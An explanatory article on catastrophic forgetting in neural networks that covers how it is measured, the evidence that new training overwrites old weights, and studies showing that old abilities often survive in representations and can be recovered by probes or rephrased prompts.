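# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks, and why retraining often leaves old abilities behind

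## What catastrophic forgetting is and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of performance on earlier material when an artificial neural network trains on new material without continuing to train on the old. Psychologists who used small networks to model human memory described it in 1989 as "catastrophic interference", and far larger networks still show it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, says that modern deep networks almost completely lack people's ability to add new skills without damaging earlier ones. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite reports of it in image classifiers, systems that learn from rewards, and large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots.

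The loss is visible in a network's answers, but it is harder to determine whether the network has also lost the information behind them.

### How a network learns, and why new learning can harm old

A neural network is a calculation built from simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum. Training adjusts the weights, and they hold whatever the network retains from it. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces inside the network. The readout is the last part of the network, which turns representations into answers. Damage to the readout can spoil every answer while the representations stay much the same.

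Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step changes a weight w to w − ηg, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to w (how fast the loss rises as w increases) and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute these slopes in a network with several layers. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

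Nothing in this rule preserves what a weight already does. The loss measures error only on the current training data, so a step can ruin the network's answer to an example outside that data without raising the loss.

A network with two weights can show how learning new material harms the old. Suppose the network computes ax + by, where x and y are the inputs and a and b are the weights. The old item has x = 1 and y = 1, and its correct output is 1. The network gets this right because training has left both weights at 0.5. The new item has x = 1 and y = 0, and its correct output is 0. Gradient descent on the new item alone lowers a to 0 but leaves b unchanged, because b doesn't affect the output when y is 0. The network now gets the new item right but outputs 0.5 for the old one instead of 1. This is called interference, where a weight change made for new material harms performance on old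 material because both use the same weights. Training on both items together would find weights that suit both, a = 0 and b = 1, because the error on the old item would increase b as a fell.

Developers usually train language models in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as medical questions with good answers or examples of how to refuse a harmful request. When the fine-tuning data contain none of the pretraining text, the model is in the same situation as the two-weight network.

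### The arithmetic experiment

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the phenomenon its name in 1989 with a demonstration that used simple addition. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) described the design in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* and rebuilt the network to check the result. The network had 28 input units, 50 units in a middle layer and 24 output units. Each digit of a problem had its own twelve input units, with three neighbouring units switched on to show its value (units 1 to 3 for 0, units 2 to 4 for 1, and so on). The remaining four input units encoded the operation, and the outputs gave the tens and units of the answer.

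In this code, neighbouring digits share two of their three active units. The inputs for 4 + 1 and 4 + 2 are therefore almost the same, but the correct answers differ, so a weight change that helps with one problem is likely to disrupt the other.

McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on the "ones" problems, sums in which one of the digits is a 1, until it made no errors. Then they trained it on the "twos" alone. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos, and to 30% after two. When they instead drew problems at random from the whole addition table for the digits 1 to 9, the same network learned all of it. One set of weights could therefore solve both kinds of problem, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the forgetting. Training on the twos alone moved the weights away from such a solution.

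Hetherington and Seidenberg got much the same result with sixteen problems in each set. The average number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch of training on the twos, and to 2.8 after five. They also scored leniently, counting an answer as correct if the output pattern was closer to the right sum than to any other possible answer.

They did object to the training schedule, since no school teaches all the ones, then all the twos, and never goes back. In a further simulation, they gradually phased in new problems while phasing out the old problems. After 35 epochs with no ones problems (2,730 trials on other sums), the network still got 91% of the ones right. A strict switch from one set to the other seems to cause most of the forgetting, at least in a network of this size. Mixing old examples into new training, which researchers now call replay, remains one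 of the simplest remedies, but it only works if the old examples are still available.

The failure also occurred outside arithmetic. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) tested networks on a standard memory task, in which items are presented one after another and studied items must later be distinguished from new ones. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. More surprisingly, their ability to distinguish studied items from new ones either declined with further learning or failed to improve steadily. This pattern is a poor fit to human memory, which the models were meant to represent.

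Both results are severe cases of a trade-off between stability and plasticity. A system that learns has to change in response to new material (plasticity) and keep what it has already learned (stability). A lookup table is perfectly stable because each new entry goes into a new row, but it has no answer for an input that lacks a row. A network can often give a sensible answer to an input it wasn't trained on, because inputs share weights and training on one changes the response to similar ones. This sharing also causes interference. Smaller learning steps, or representations that overlap less, can reduce interference, but they usually slow learning or worsen generalisation. People manage the trade-off better than McCloskey and Cohen's network did. Hetherington and Seidenberg note that in experiments on verbal learning, unlearning is virtually never complete.

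### Four ways to measure what is left

The obvious measure of forgetting is accuracy on the old task, the share of old items that the network still gets right after the new training. It is easy to measure, and it may be all that matters to someone who only wants to use the network. But it cannot distinguish erasure, where the stored information is lost and must be learned again, from suppression, where the behaviour is lost but the information that supports it remains in the weights. Palit and colleagues point out that a language model's accuracy at a single moment in training does not show whether knowledge is gone or hidden, and that earlier researchers had already restored lost abilities with a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples. Forgetting that appears in the answers while the knowledge is still stored is called spurious forgetting.

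Savings is a measure of memory that Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced to psychology in 1885. For a network, it compares how much training is needed to relearn forgotten material with how much is needed to learn new material of equal difficulty. If new problems take 20 epochs and forgotten ones take 5, the saving is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The two sets must be equally hard, because a network may relearn easy material quickly without having retained any of it. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied the measure to the arithmetic network and found that it relearned the ones sums faster than it learned a new set.

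A linear probe tests whether information remains in a network's representations without retraining the network. The experimenter freezes the weights, records the network's internal activity for a set of inputs, and trains a simple classifier on those recordings. For each possible answer, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the activity, then picks the answer with the highest total. The experimenter then tests the probe on inputs it was not trained on. A good score means that the information is present in the representations and easy to extract, even if the network's own readout no longer extracts it. It does not mean that the network uses the information, or ever did. A poor score does not prove that the information is gone, since it may be there in a form that no weighted sum can pick out.

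In a held-out recovery test, the experimenter retrains the network on some of the forgotten items and then tests it on the rest. If the network recovers those too, it must have retained something of them, provided that nobody could infer them from the retrained items. Arbitrary facts are much better material for this test than sums, because sums follow a rule and a network might work out 7 + 1 afresh from similar sums.

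In people too, relearning a few words of a forgotten language seems to bring back others, an effect known as free-lunch learning. Earlier work proved that the effect occurs in simple linear networks when random drift in the weights causes the forgetting. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) proved that when the weights instead decay towards zero, relearning some associations makes the others worse. Held-out recovery is therefore strong evidence that something survived, but its absence proves much less. If all the weights shrink by the same proportion, their whole pattern remains at lower strength, yet by this theorem the network would still fail the test.

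The four measures can give very different results for the same network. Suppose a network has learned the birthplaces of 200 fictitious people, each assigned at random to one of four towns. Its developers then fine-tune it on 200 other people, all born in a fifth town. When asked about the original 200, the network now names the fifth town every time, so its accuracy on the old task is zero.

The developers then train a linear probe on the network's activity for 100 of the original people. The probe gives the right town for 95 of the other 100, where guessing among four towns would give about 25. Next they retrain a copy of the network on the first 100 people only, and its accuracy on the other 100 rises to 90%. If retraining had only taught the network to choose among the four old towns again, that accuracy would be about 25%. Another copy relearns all 200 people in 3 epochs, while a comparable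 set of new people takes 30, a saving of 90%. The fine-tuning has evidently shifted the network's answers towards the fifth town and left most of the older facts in place. If it had erased them, accuracy after fine-tuning would still be zero, but the probe and the retrained copy would both score about 25% on the held-out people, and the saving would be close to zero.

### Three accounts of the loss

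Researchers have given three accounts of what happens when a network forgets. The first is that the weight changes that store new material destroy the information those weights held before. The second is that the old information survives, but the network can no longer use it to produce answers. The third is that both happen, with a quick, reversible loss of access and a slower, irreversible loss of the information itself. Palit and colleagues defend a version of this third account.

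If a developer wants to keep an old skill, suppression is a milder fault than loss, since a little retraining may restore the skill. If the developer wants the model to forget, suppression is worse for the same reason. Developers fine-tune language models to stop giving, say, instructions for making a weapon, and newer methods, called unlearning, train a finished model to lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. A model that scores zero on a test of dangerous questions may have lost the knowledge, or may only have stopped producing it. In the second case, a short course of further training could bring the knowledge back, and anyone with modest equipment can attempt that on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights.

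## The case that new training overwrites what was learned before

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) attributes catastrophic forgetting to overwriting. The claim is hard to test in this loose form, but other researchers have made it precise enough to predict how much damage a given weight change will do.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Item A has input (1, 0) and target 1, and item B has input (0.6, 0.8) and target −0.4. After training on A, the weights are (1, 0), so the network gets A exactly right. It outputs 0.6 for B, which is 1 too high.

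The slope of B's loss with respect to each weight is the error multiplied by the input on that weight. Gradient descent on B alone therefore changes the weights in proportion to B's inputs, lowering w₁ by 0.6 for every 0.8 it lowers w₂. The error reaches zero at (0.4, −0.8), where the output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.4.

That drop of 0.6 equals the overlap between the two inputs multiplied by the error on B. The overlap is the sum of the inputs' entry-by-entry products, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. (The drop equals the overlap times the error, with no further scaling, because B's input has length 1.) Learning B would not have harmed A if the inputs had no overlap or if the network had already been right about B.

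The network had enough capacity for both items, since the weights (1, −1.25) fit them exactly. Alternating between A and B during training would bring the network towards those weights. A's error after each turn on B would be 0.6, then about 0.22, then about 0.08, and so on towards zero. The order of training therefore caused the forgetting, as it did in McCloskey and Cohen's addition network.

Training on B nonetheless erased some information. The weights have one part that lies along B's input and another at right angles to it. Training on B changed the part along B's input from 0.6 to −0.4. It would have ended at −0.4 from any starting value, so the old value can't be recovered from the new weights. The part at right angles stayed exactly where training on A had left it.

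### Curvature, distance and direction

Real networks are not linear, but close to a set of trained weights a similar calculation works. Write L for the loss on the old task, w for the weights after training on that task, and Δ for the total change that the new training makes to them. A Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function near a known point, gives

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

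Here g is the list of slopes of the old loss, one per weight, and g·Δ is the first-order term. H, the Hessian, is a table that records how fast each slope changes as each weight moves, which makes it a measure of curvature. If training on the old task reached a minimum, every slope there is zero and the first-order term vanishes. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, use this to write forgetting, the rise in the old loss, as

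forgetting ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The weight change Δ appears twice because loss near a minimum grows with the square of the distance, so moving twice as far in the same direction increases the loss four times as much. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the old loss forms a steep-sided valley, a small step across it raises the loss sharply, while a long step along the flat floor barely changes it. In the two-weight example, A's loss has curvature 1 along w₁ and 0 along w₂. The change was (−0.6, −0.8), so the formula gives ½ × 0.6² = 0.18, which is exactly half the squared error on A. The change in w₂ was larger but did not increase A's loss.

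Mirzadeh and colleagues also derive an upper limit on forgetting, which is half the largest curvature at the old minimum times the squared distance the weights move. They acknowledge that this second-order approximation can be arbitrarily bad for large movements, but argue that networks with far more weights than they need tend to have well-behaved losses around their minima. To test the idea, they trained networks on handwritten digits and then on the same digits with the pixels shuffled, with settings that favoured either wide, flat minima or narrow ones. Forgetting averaged 1.6 on their measure when both tasks used the flat-minimum settings and 19.4 when neither did. It averaged 4.8 when only the old task used them and 12.5 when only the new task did. The shape of the old minimum mattered most, as the formula implies, although these settings can also change how far the weights move.

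In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 10% of the weight change from training on a new task lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions. This alignment made forgetting about a thousand times worse than random changes of the same size would have. It appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar data cannot be the whole explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the weight change as roughly random. Very few directions are steep in a network with millions of weights, and a random change would almost entirely miss them, so they expected their ceiling to be loose.

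Peng and colleagues trace the alignment to the old weights. After training, each layer tends to pass on a few directions of activity strongly and the rest weakly. The curvature of the old loss and the slopes of the new loss both depend on signals that travel through those layers, so both are concentrated in the same few directions. Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for deep networks made only of linear layers, and find that the effect is minimal with one layer and appears as soon as there are two. If this is right, learning a new task changes a deep network's weights in the directions where the old task is most easily damaged, even when nothing in the new data requires it.

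The formula also works in language models, within limits. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned small models on computer code and compared the rise in pretraining loss with the quadratic prediction. The prediction was close when the fine-tuning steps were small. It was too high with larger steps or after very long pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

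Watts and colleagues also changed the curvature directly, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each training step from a nearby point where the loss is higher and so steers the model towards flatter regions. When a model of 60 million weights pretrained this way learned the code, its pretraining loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary model that learned the code equally well. A model of a billion weights lost 31% less general ability after fine-tuning on mathematics when the method was used only in a late stage of pretraining. There was no such benefit after fine-tuning on a music dataset, and they leave the reason open.

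### When the slope matters after all

The quadratic formula describes the total change in the old loss over a training run that starts at a minimum. After the first update, the weights have left that minimum and the old loss has a slope again, so whether the next small step helps or harms the old task depends mainly on that slope. The two descriptions are consistent because, when the old loss is exactly quadratic, the first-order effects of many tiny steps add up to exactly ½ ΔᵀHΔ. Which term dominates depends on whether one considers a single update or the whole run. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) bounds the damage from each update by the sum of a term proportional to the step's length and a term proportional to its square, which is negligible when the step is short enough.

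Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, checked this on single updates. They taught small language models to label sentences by sentiment, then trained them to label news stories by topic. In the main sample, 19 updates caused a large rise in the loss on the sentiment task and passed the numerical checks. The slope at the start of the step accounted for most of the rise in 17 of these updates, and curvature contributed substantially in the other two.

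The models they studied were trained with momentum, so each update combined the current gradient with a fading average of earlier ones. They found that over each of the 13 runs they reconstructed in detail, the accumulated gradients pushed probability away from the old answers, while the current gradient on balance pushed it back. Clearing the accumulated average partway through training left a lower old-task loss 32 updates later in all six sets of runs that used the standard optimiser. Part of that gain may reflect less progress on the new task, because when they compared runs at two matched levels of new-task learning, the gain disappeared at one level in one model. Even so, some of the overwriting seems to come from the way the optimiser carries old gradients forward, which isn't required to learn the new examples.

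Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, found that a good first-order model of each training step doesn't forecast which facts a run will destroy. They tracked 64 facts in each run, in networks of up to 14 billion weights. For each fact they measured the margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one. They nudged the weights slightly, recorded how the margins changed, and built a first-order model from the results. It predicted the effect of further nudges almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five forecasts of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest network, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest on which they had checked the predictions.

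The measurements could identify facts that were safe from forgetting. Before the test runs, Su and Zhang computed how much each fact's sensitivity to nudges would change during training, and compared that with the fact's distance from being forgotten. When the change was smaller than the distance, they saw no forgetting in 44,976 checks, each of one fact in one run. Most of the other facts survived too, so failing this test is weak evidence that a particular fact will be forgotten. The runs were short, at 40 to 80 steps, and used a simple optimiser. The results suggest that calculations of overwriting are reliable near the old weights, and that much of the forgetting happens further from them.

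### How overlap and disagreement combine

In a network with a middle layer, the readout takes its input from that layer's activity, so two items can interfere when their representations there overlap, even if their raw inputs look nothing alike. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) made the strong claim that forgetting is "a direct consequence of the overlap of distributed representations".

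French measured how much two representations overlap by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the smaller values are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the overlap is 0.3. To reduce overlap, French added a training step called activation sharpening, which slightly raises the activity of the one or few most active units, lowers the rest, and adjusts the incoming weights to make the change last. Backpropagation barely changes the weights leading out of a nearly inactive unit, so training on an item that uses only one or two units disturbs little of what the network learned before.

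The test used a network with eight middle units. It learned eleven associations, then a twelfth, and French counted the training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. After ordinary training, relearning took an average of 330 cycles over twenty runs. Sharpening one unit reduced the average to 81, and sharpening two reduced it to 53. With three units it rose to 175, and sharpening four or more gave no benefit. Relearning time rose and fell with the measured overlap.

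This is decent support for the claim in a tiny network, but French measured relearning time. When he first tested the old association, at least one output was almost completely wrong in nearly every case. Less overlap seems to have made the loss easier to repair more than it prevented it. French also expected the sharpened network to generalise less well.

In the two-weight example, the damage was overlap times error, so overlap alone doesn't determine how much a network forgets. The more a new task resembles the old one, the larger the overlap, but a network that has learned the old task makes smaller errors on the new one. Suppose the error were one minus the overlap. Tasks that are half alike would then interfere most, with damage of 0.25 at an overlap of 0.5, compared with 0.09 at an overlap of 0.1 or 0.9.

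Lee and colleagues found this pattern in a setting where they could control exactly how similar the tasks were. They generated each task with a small fixed network, the teacher, and trained another network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Each teacher had one middle unit and the student had two, so the student had room for both tasks. The student also kept a separate readout for each task. Training on the second task therefore did not change the first readout, and any forgetting had to come from changes in the shared first layer.

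The student forgot the first task most when the two teachers' first-layer weights were partly similar, which matches earlier experiments with image classifiers. When the weights were at right angles, the student kept the first task intact for a while and then lost a little of it. When they were identical, its error on the first task jumped at the switch but then fell back to a low level. Lee and colleagues hypothesize that a student can use one unit for each of two unrelated teachers, but that partly similar teachers are harder to separate.

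They then used much wider networks to distinguish two kinds of similarity. Sorting digits into odd and even, and then into small and large, requires the same features of the image but different readouts. Counting blue squares and then red circles requires different features but could use the same readout. When they held either kind of similarity fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of the other. Very similar tasks caused the largest temporary errors, which further training on the new task corrected, but moderately similar tasks caused the greatest lasting damage. So a network can lose an old skill and regain it without retraining on old examples, if the new task teaches the same features.

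### Guarding the weights that matter

If overwriting causes forgetting, then protecting the weights that the old task depends on should prevent it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tested this with a method called elastic weight consolidation. It trains the network on the new task with a penalty added to the loss:

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

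The sum runs over all weights i, where wᵢ* is the weight's value at the end of the old task and Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on that weight. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs for weights that matter more to the old task.

Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which averages the squared slopes of the network's log-probabilities. Near a minimum, it equals the curvature of the loss and takes much less computation. The penalty therefore limits forgetting by using a simplified version of the quadratic formula for it, which treats each weight separately and ignores how changes in several weights combine.

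In the two-weight example, the penalty holds w₁ at 1 and leaves w₂ free, because A's loss has curvature only along w₁. Training on B alone now ends at (1, −1.25), which solves both items. An equally stiff penalty on both weights would do worse. With a stiffness of 1, training would stop at an output of 0.7 for A, where the target is 1, and 0.1 for B, where the target is −0.4.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in a real network trained on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with its own fixed shuffling of the pixels. Under plain gradient descent, error on the first task rose steeply as soon as training on the second began. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the second task and retained the first. Earlier attempts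 had handled at most two shufflings, but this method handled a long series with only a modest rise in error.

When the shuffling affected most of the image, the tasks relied on different weights near the input but still shared weights near the output, so the network hadn't set aside a separate region for each task.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the network played ten Atari video games in turn. They scored each game from 0 for random play to at most 1 for human level. With plain training, the total across all ten games stayed below 1, because learning one game ruined the network's play on the others. With the penalty, the network learned to play several. This result is harder to attribute to the penalty alone than the one with digits, because the system could also recognise which game it was playing, kept a short-term store of experience for each game, and had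 a few weights reserved for each.

Later work has moved from protecting single weights to protecting whole directions in weight space. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) uses the same quadratic formula to justify steering a language model's updates away from directions in which the loss on earlier tasks curves steeply. Watts and colleagues found that elastic weight consolidation worked even better on a model pretrained to reach a flat region of the loss. Together, these interventions are strong evidence that weight changes in sensitive directions cause performance on earlier tasks to drop.

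### What a drop in accuracy leaves open

The claim that those changes destroy the stored information needs further evidence. The quadratic formula predicts how far the old loss will rise, but that loss, like accuracy, measures only outputs. Elastic weight consolidation doesn't provide the evidence either, because holding the important weights still would prevent both erasure and suppression. Even in the two-weight network, the fall in A's output from 1 to 0.4 doesn't show that one part of the old solution is permanently lost and the other part is unchanged.

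Ruscio and colleagues distinguished two ways a language model can lose an answer. It can become worse at choosing between the old answers, or it can shift probability away from all of them towards other words. In three runs of one model, accuracy on the sentiment task fell to zero because the model always gave some unrelated word the highest probability. Between the two old answers, it still ranked the right one higher for 63%, 78% and 81% of the sentences, compared with 50% for guessing. The combined probability of the old answers fell in all 18 runs, but the model's predictions between them improved in 16.

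*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in models trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning on text that lacked some of the grammar's rules soon stopped the models from using those rules when generating text. The models could still interpret the rules when they appeared in context and use them to predict what came next. That ability also deteriorated, but only after much longer fine-tuning.

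## The case that old abilities survive and go unused

Psychologists distinguished losing information from losing access to it well before researchers applied the distinction to neural networks. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, had people study lists of words grouped under category names. Some people then tried to recall the words unaided, while others saw the category names as cues and recalled more. Everyone had studied the words in the same way, so the people without cues had evidently stored many words that they failed to produce. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available in memory but not accessible.

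The corresponding claim about neural networks is that new training leaves much of the old information in the weights but stops the network from using it to produce answers. Fast relearning would be consistent with this claim, but relearning changes the weights being studied. A cleaner test keeps the weights fixed and either measures the network's internal activity or changes its input.

### Reading the activity of a forgetful network

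Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers of three standard designs (DenseNet, ResNet and VGG) to sort pictures into five categories, and then to sort other pictures into five new ones. Each task had its own readout, so the networks forgot the first task because of changes in the layers that both tasks shared. The researchers then trained a linear model, as a probe, on each network's activity for pictures from the first task.

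| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Network after the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Linear model on the forgetful network's activity | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Linear model on an untrained network's activity | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The DenseNet lost 39 points, and the linear model recovered 33 of them. For the other two designs, the linear model came within about a point of the original accuracy.

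The last row is a control that uses networks with random weights. A network turns each picture into far more numbers than the picture has pixels, and with enough numbers a linear model can sometimes separate categories even if the numbers come from an arbitrary calculation. The linear model was much less accurate with random weights, so the recovery depended on something that training had put into the weights.

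Before the second task, the linear model relied mostly on the network's final layers. Afterwards it relied more on earlier ones, which suggests that the damage was concentrated near the output. Ramasesh and colleagues checked this by resetting some layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Restoring the upper layers raised accuracy on the first task much more than restoring the same number of lower layers. The network's former upper layers could therefore still use the output of the altered lower layers, without the help of a new classifier.

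Ramasesh and colleagues had also compared each layer's activity before and after the second task, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score stayed close to 1 in the early layers and fell to about 0.2 at the top of the ResNet. But a large change in activity doesn't necessarily mean that information is lost. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network whose last layer of features is shuffled into a different order. The readout is still matched to the old order, so the network gives wrong answers, but the features still contain all the information and a new readout could use it.

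Davari and colleagues proposed measuring forgetting in a network's representations by how far a linear probe's accuracy falls. The experimenter trains one probe on the network just after it learns the old task and another on the network as it is later, then compares their scores on the old task. On the same pair of tasks, the ResNet's own accuracy fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a probe on its top layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. In the two earliest blocks of layers, probe accuracy rose by about a point.

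The gap was wider after a sequence of ten tasks with ten categories each. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82% to 21%, where guessing would score 10%, while a probe on the network's representations still reached 65%. A network that kept replaying twenty old pictures per category scored 61%, and a probe on it reached 76%. Omitting replay therefore lowered the network's own accuracy by 40 points but probe accuracy by only 11. Making the network four times wider raised probe accuracy by about 6 points but left its own accuracy almost unchanged.

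Davari and colleagues also found that rebuilding a usable readout can take only a few pictures per category. They took a network trained with a loss that draws pictures of the same category together, averaged its activity over five pictures from each category, and assigned each test picture to the category with the nearest average. This scored 48% on the first of the ten tasks, without further change to the network.

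### What a probe can get wrong

*Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that researchers still measure the forgetting of representations in several ways. One of these, the linear probe, has two weaknesses. It trains on labelled examples of the old task, so the probe itself may learn the task. It may also decode information that the network never used.

The first weakness is serious for image tasks, because many of them depend on the same features, such as edges, fur or wheels. If a network learned to detect fur during the second task, a probe on it may learn to tell cats from ships even if the network was never trained on either. The control with random weights does not rule this out, because an untrained network has not learned such features from any task.

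Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) used a stricter control in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. They trained one network on 19 image tasks in turn and a second on the same sequence with one task left out, so the second could not have retained anything specific to that task. They repeated this for each of the first nine tasks. Just after the first network trained on the task in question, its probe accuracy was 12 to 23 points higher than the second network's. By the end of the sequence, the gap had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Almost everything a probe could still detect about the old task was therefore also present in a network that had never trained on it.

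Hess and colleagues also argue that one should compare the loss with what the network gained from the task in the first place. They define relative forgetting as

relative forgetting = (A_after − A_later) / (A_after − A_before)

where A_before, A_after and A_later are accuracies just before training on the task, just after it, and after further tasks. Suppose probe accuracy goes from 70% to 85% and later falls to 71%. The drop is only 14 points, but it is 93% of the gain. Suppose the network's own accuracy goes from 20% to 85% and back to 22%. That drop is 63 points, or 97% of the gain. The two losses look very different in absolute terms and almost the same in relative terms.

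By this measure, forgetting in Hess and colleagues' experiments was about as severe in the representations as in the outputs, except on the first few tasks. Those tasks seemed to resist forgetting because they taught general features that later tasks kept using. The lost features were also somewhat useful for other tasks. When the researchers saved a copy of the network after every task and gave a probe the activity of all the copies together, its accuracy on a task outside the sequence improved almost three times as much after the first task as it did when the probe used only the current network.

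Given this control, the earlier probe results still show that a network can give wrong answers on an old task while its representations remain useful for it. The useful features may have come from elsewhere, though, so the results do not establish that the network remembered the task.

A more recent and less rigorous study, Trivedi and Melwani's *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), has the same problem. They trained a network on ten picture tasks. Accuracy on the first task fell from 55% to zero, while probe accuracy fell only from 62% to 47%. They conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure of access, but they did not train a twin network that skipped the first task. Probes on the two earliest blocks scored slightly higher at the end than they had after the first task, as one would expect if the network learned shared features from later tasks. Guessing among the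 first task's ten categories would score 10%, so a score of zero suggests that the network had stopped giving any of that task's labels. The score is therefore a poor measure of the network's ability to choose between them.

The other weakness of probes is that they may decode information the network never used. Checking for this requires intervening on the network itself, as Ramasesh and colleagues did when they restored its old upper layers. Their experiment showed that those layers could turn the surviving activity into correct answers, which a separate classifier cannot show.

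### How long the unused information lasts

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) distinguish shallow forgetting, a loss of accuracy in the network's answers, from deep forgetting, a loss of accuracy in a new linear probe trained on its representations. They found a gap between the two in several kinds of image network. Replaying a small store of old pictures was enough to keep the old categories separable in the network's representations. Keeping the answers accurate required a far larger store, and the gap closed completely only when nearly all the old data were available.

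They trace the gap to how a network fits a handful of stored examples. It packs their representations tightly around the average for each category, which leaves many boundaries that separate the stored examples perfectly. Other pictures from the same categories are more spread out, and most of those boundaries misclassify some of them. A boundary that works for all the pictures exists, but the stored examples provide too little information for the readout to find it.

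Deep forgetting was not always small in their measurements. In one difficult test, they narrowed the network to ten features before the readout and replayed 5% of the old pictures. When the network had to choose among all the categories it had met, its accuracy on old tasks fell by 52 points and probe accuracy by 26, so about half the loss was in the representations. When each task had its own readout, the losses were 18 and 15 points, so the readout accounted for little of the forgetting. But networks first trained on a large general collection of pictures had almost no deep forgetting. Language models also start from broad pretraining, so they may be closer to this case.

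Without replay, whatever survives is fragile. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that soon after a switch of task, the network represented the old categories much as it represented categories it had never seen. The directions of activity that separated the current categories no longer carried the average differences between the old ones. Those differences remained only in directions that the current task did not use, where training on new examples leaves them alone but weight decay does not. Weight decay is a common training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Lanzillotta and colleagues derive the average representation of an old category, late in training on the new task, as

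μ(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) μ(t₀)

Here μ(t₀) is the part of the average that lies in the unused directions at step t₀, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. One of the paper's main networks used η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, so each step removes one part in 100,000 of this average, which halves in about 69,000 steps. The spread of individual pictures around the average does not shrink to zero in the same way, so the old categories become harder to tell apart. Weight decay also helps protect the old signal by limiting the growth of the activity used for the current categories, which would otherwise drown out that signal faster.

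### Finding the old skill with a different prompt

A language model can translate, summarise or continue a pattern depending on the prompt, so an experimenter can look for a lost skill by changing the prompt. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) propose that a model implicitly infers the task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The model may then fail at an old task because it infers a different task from the prompt.

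One can write the idea as a sum over the tasks the model might perform:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, prompt)

The first factor on the right is the weight the model gives to each task, and the second is the answer it would give if that were the correct task. An old skill can fade from the outputs when only the first factor changes.

Suppose a prompt fits two tasks equally well, continuing a pattern and answering a question, and the model at first gives each a weight of 50%. Fine-tuning on questions then shifts the odds to 19 to 1 in favour of answering a question, which leaves pattern continuation with a weight of 5%. Someone now rewords the prompt so that it is 100 times more typical of pattern continuation than of question answering. The odds become 100 to 19 in favour of pattern continuation, and its weight rises to 84%. The model continues the pattern again,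 even though rewording the prompt changed none of the network's parameters.

This account predicts that the old skill will return when a prompt calls for it but looks unlike the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning had destroyed the skill, no rewording would help. Kotha and colleagues found that such prompts do recover lost abilities.

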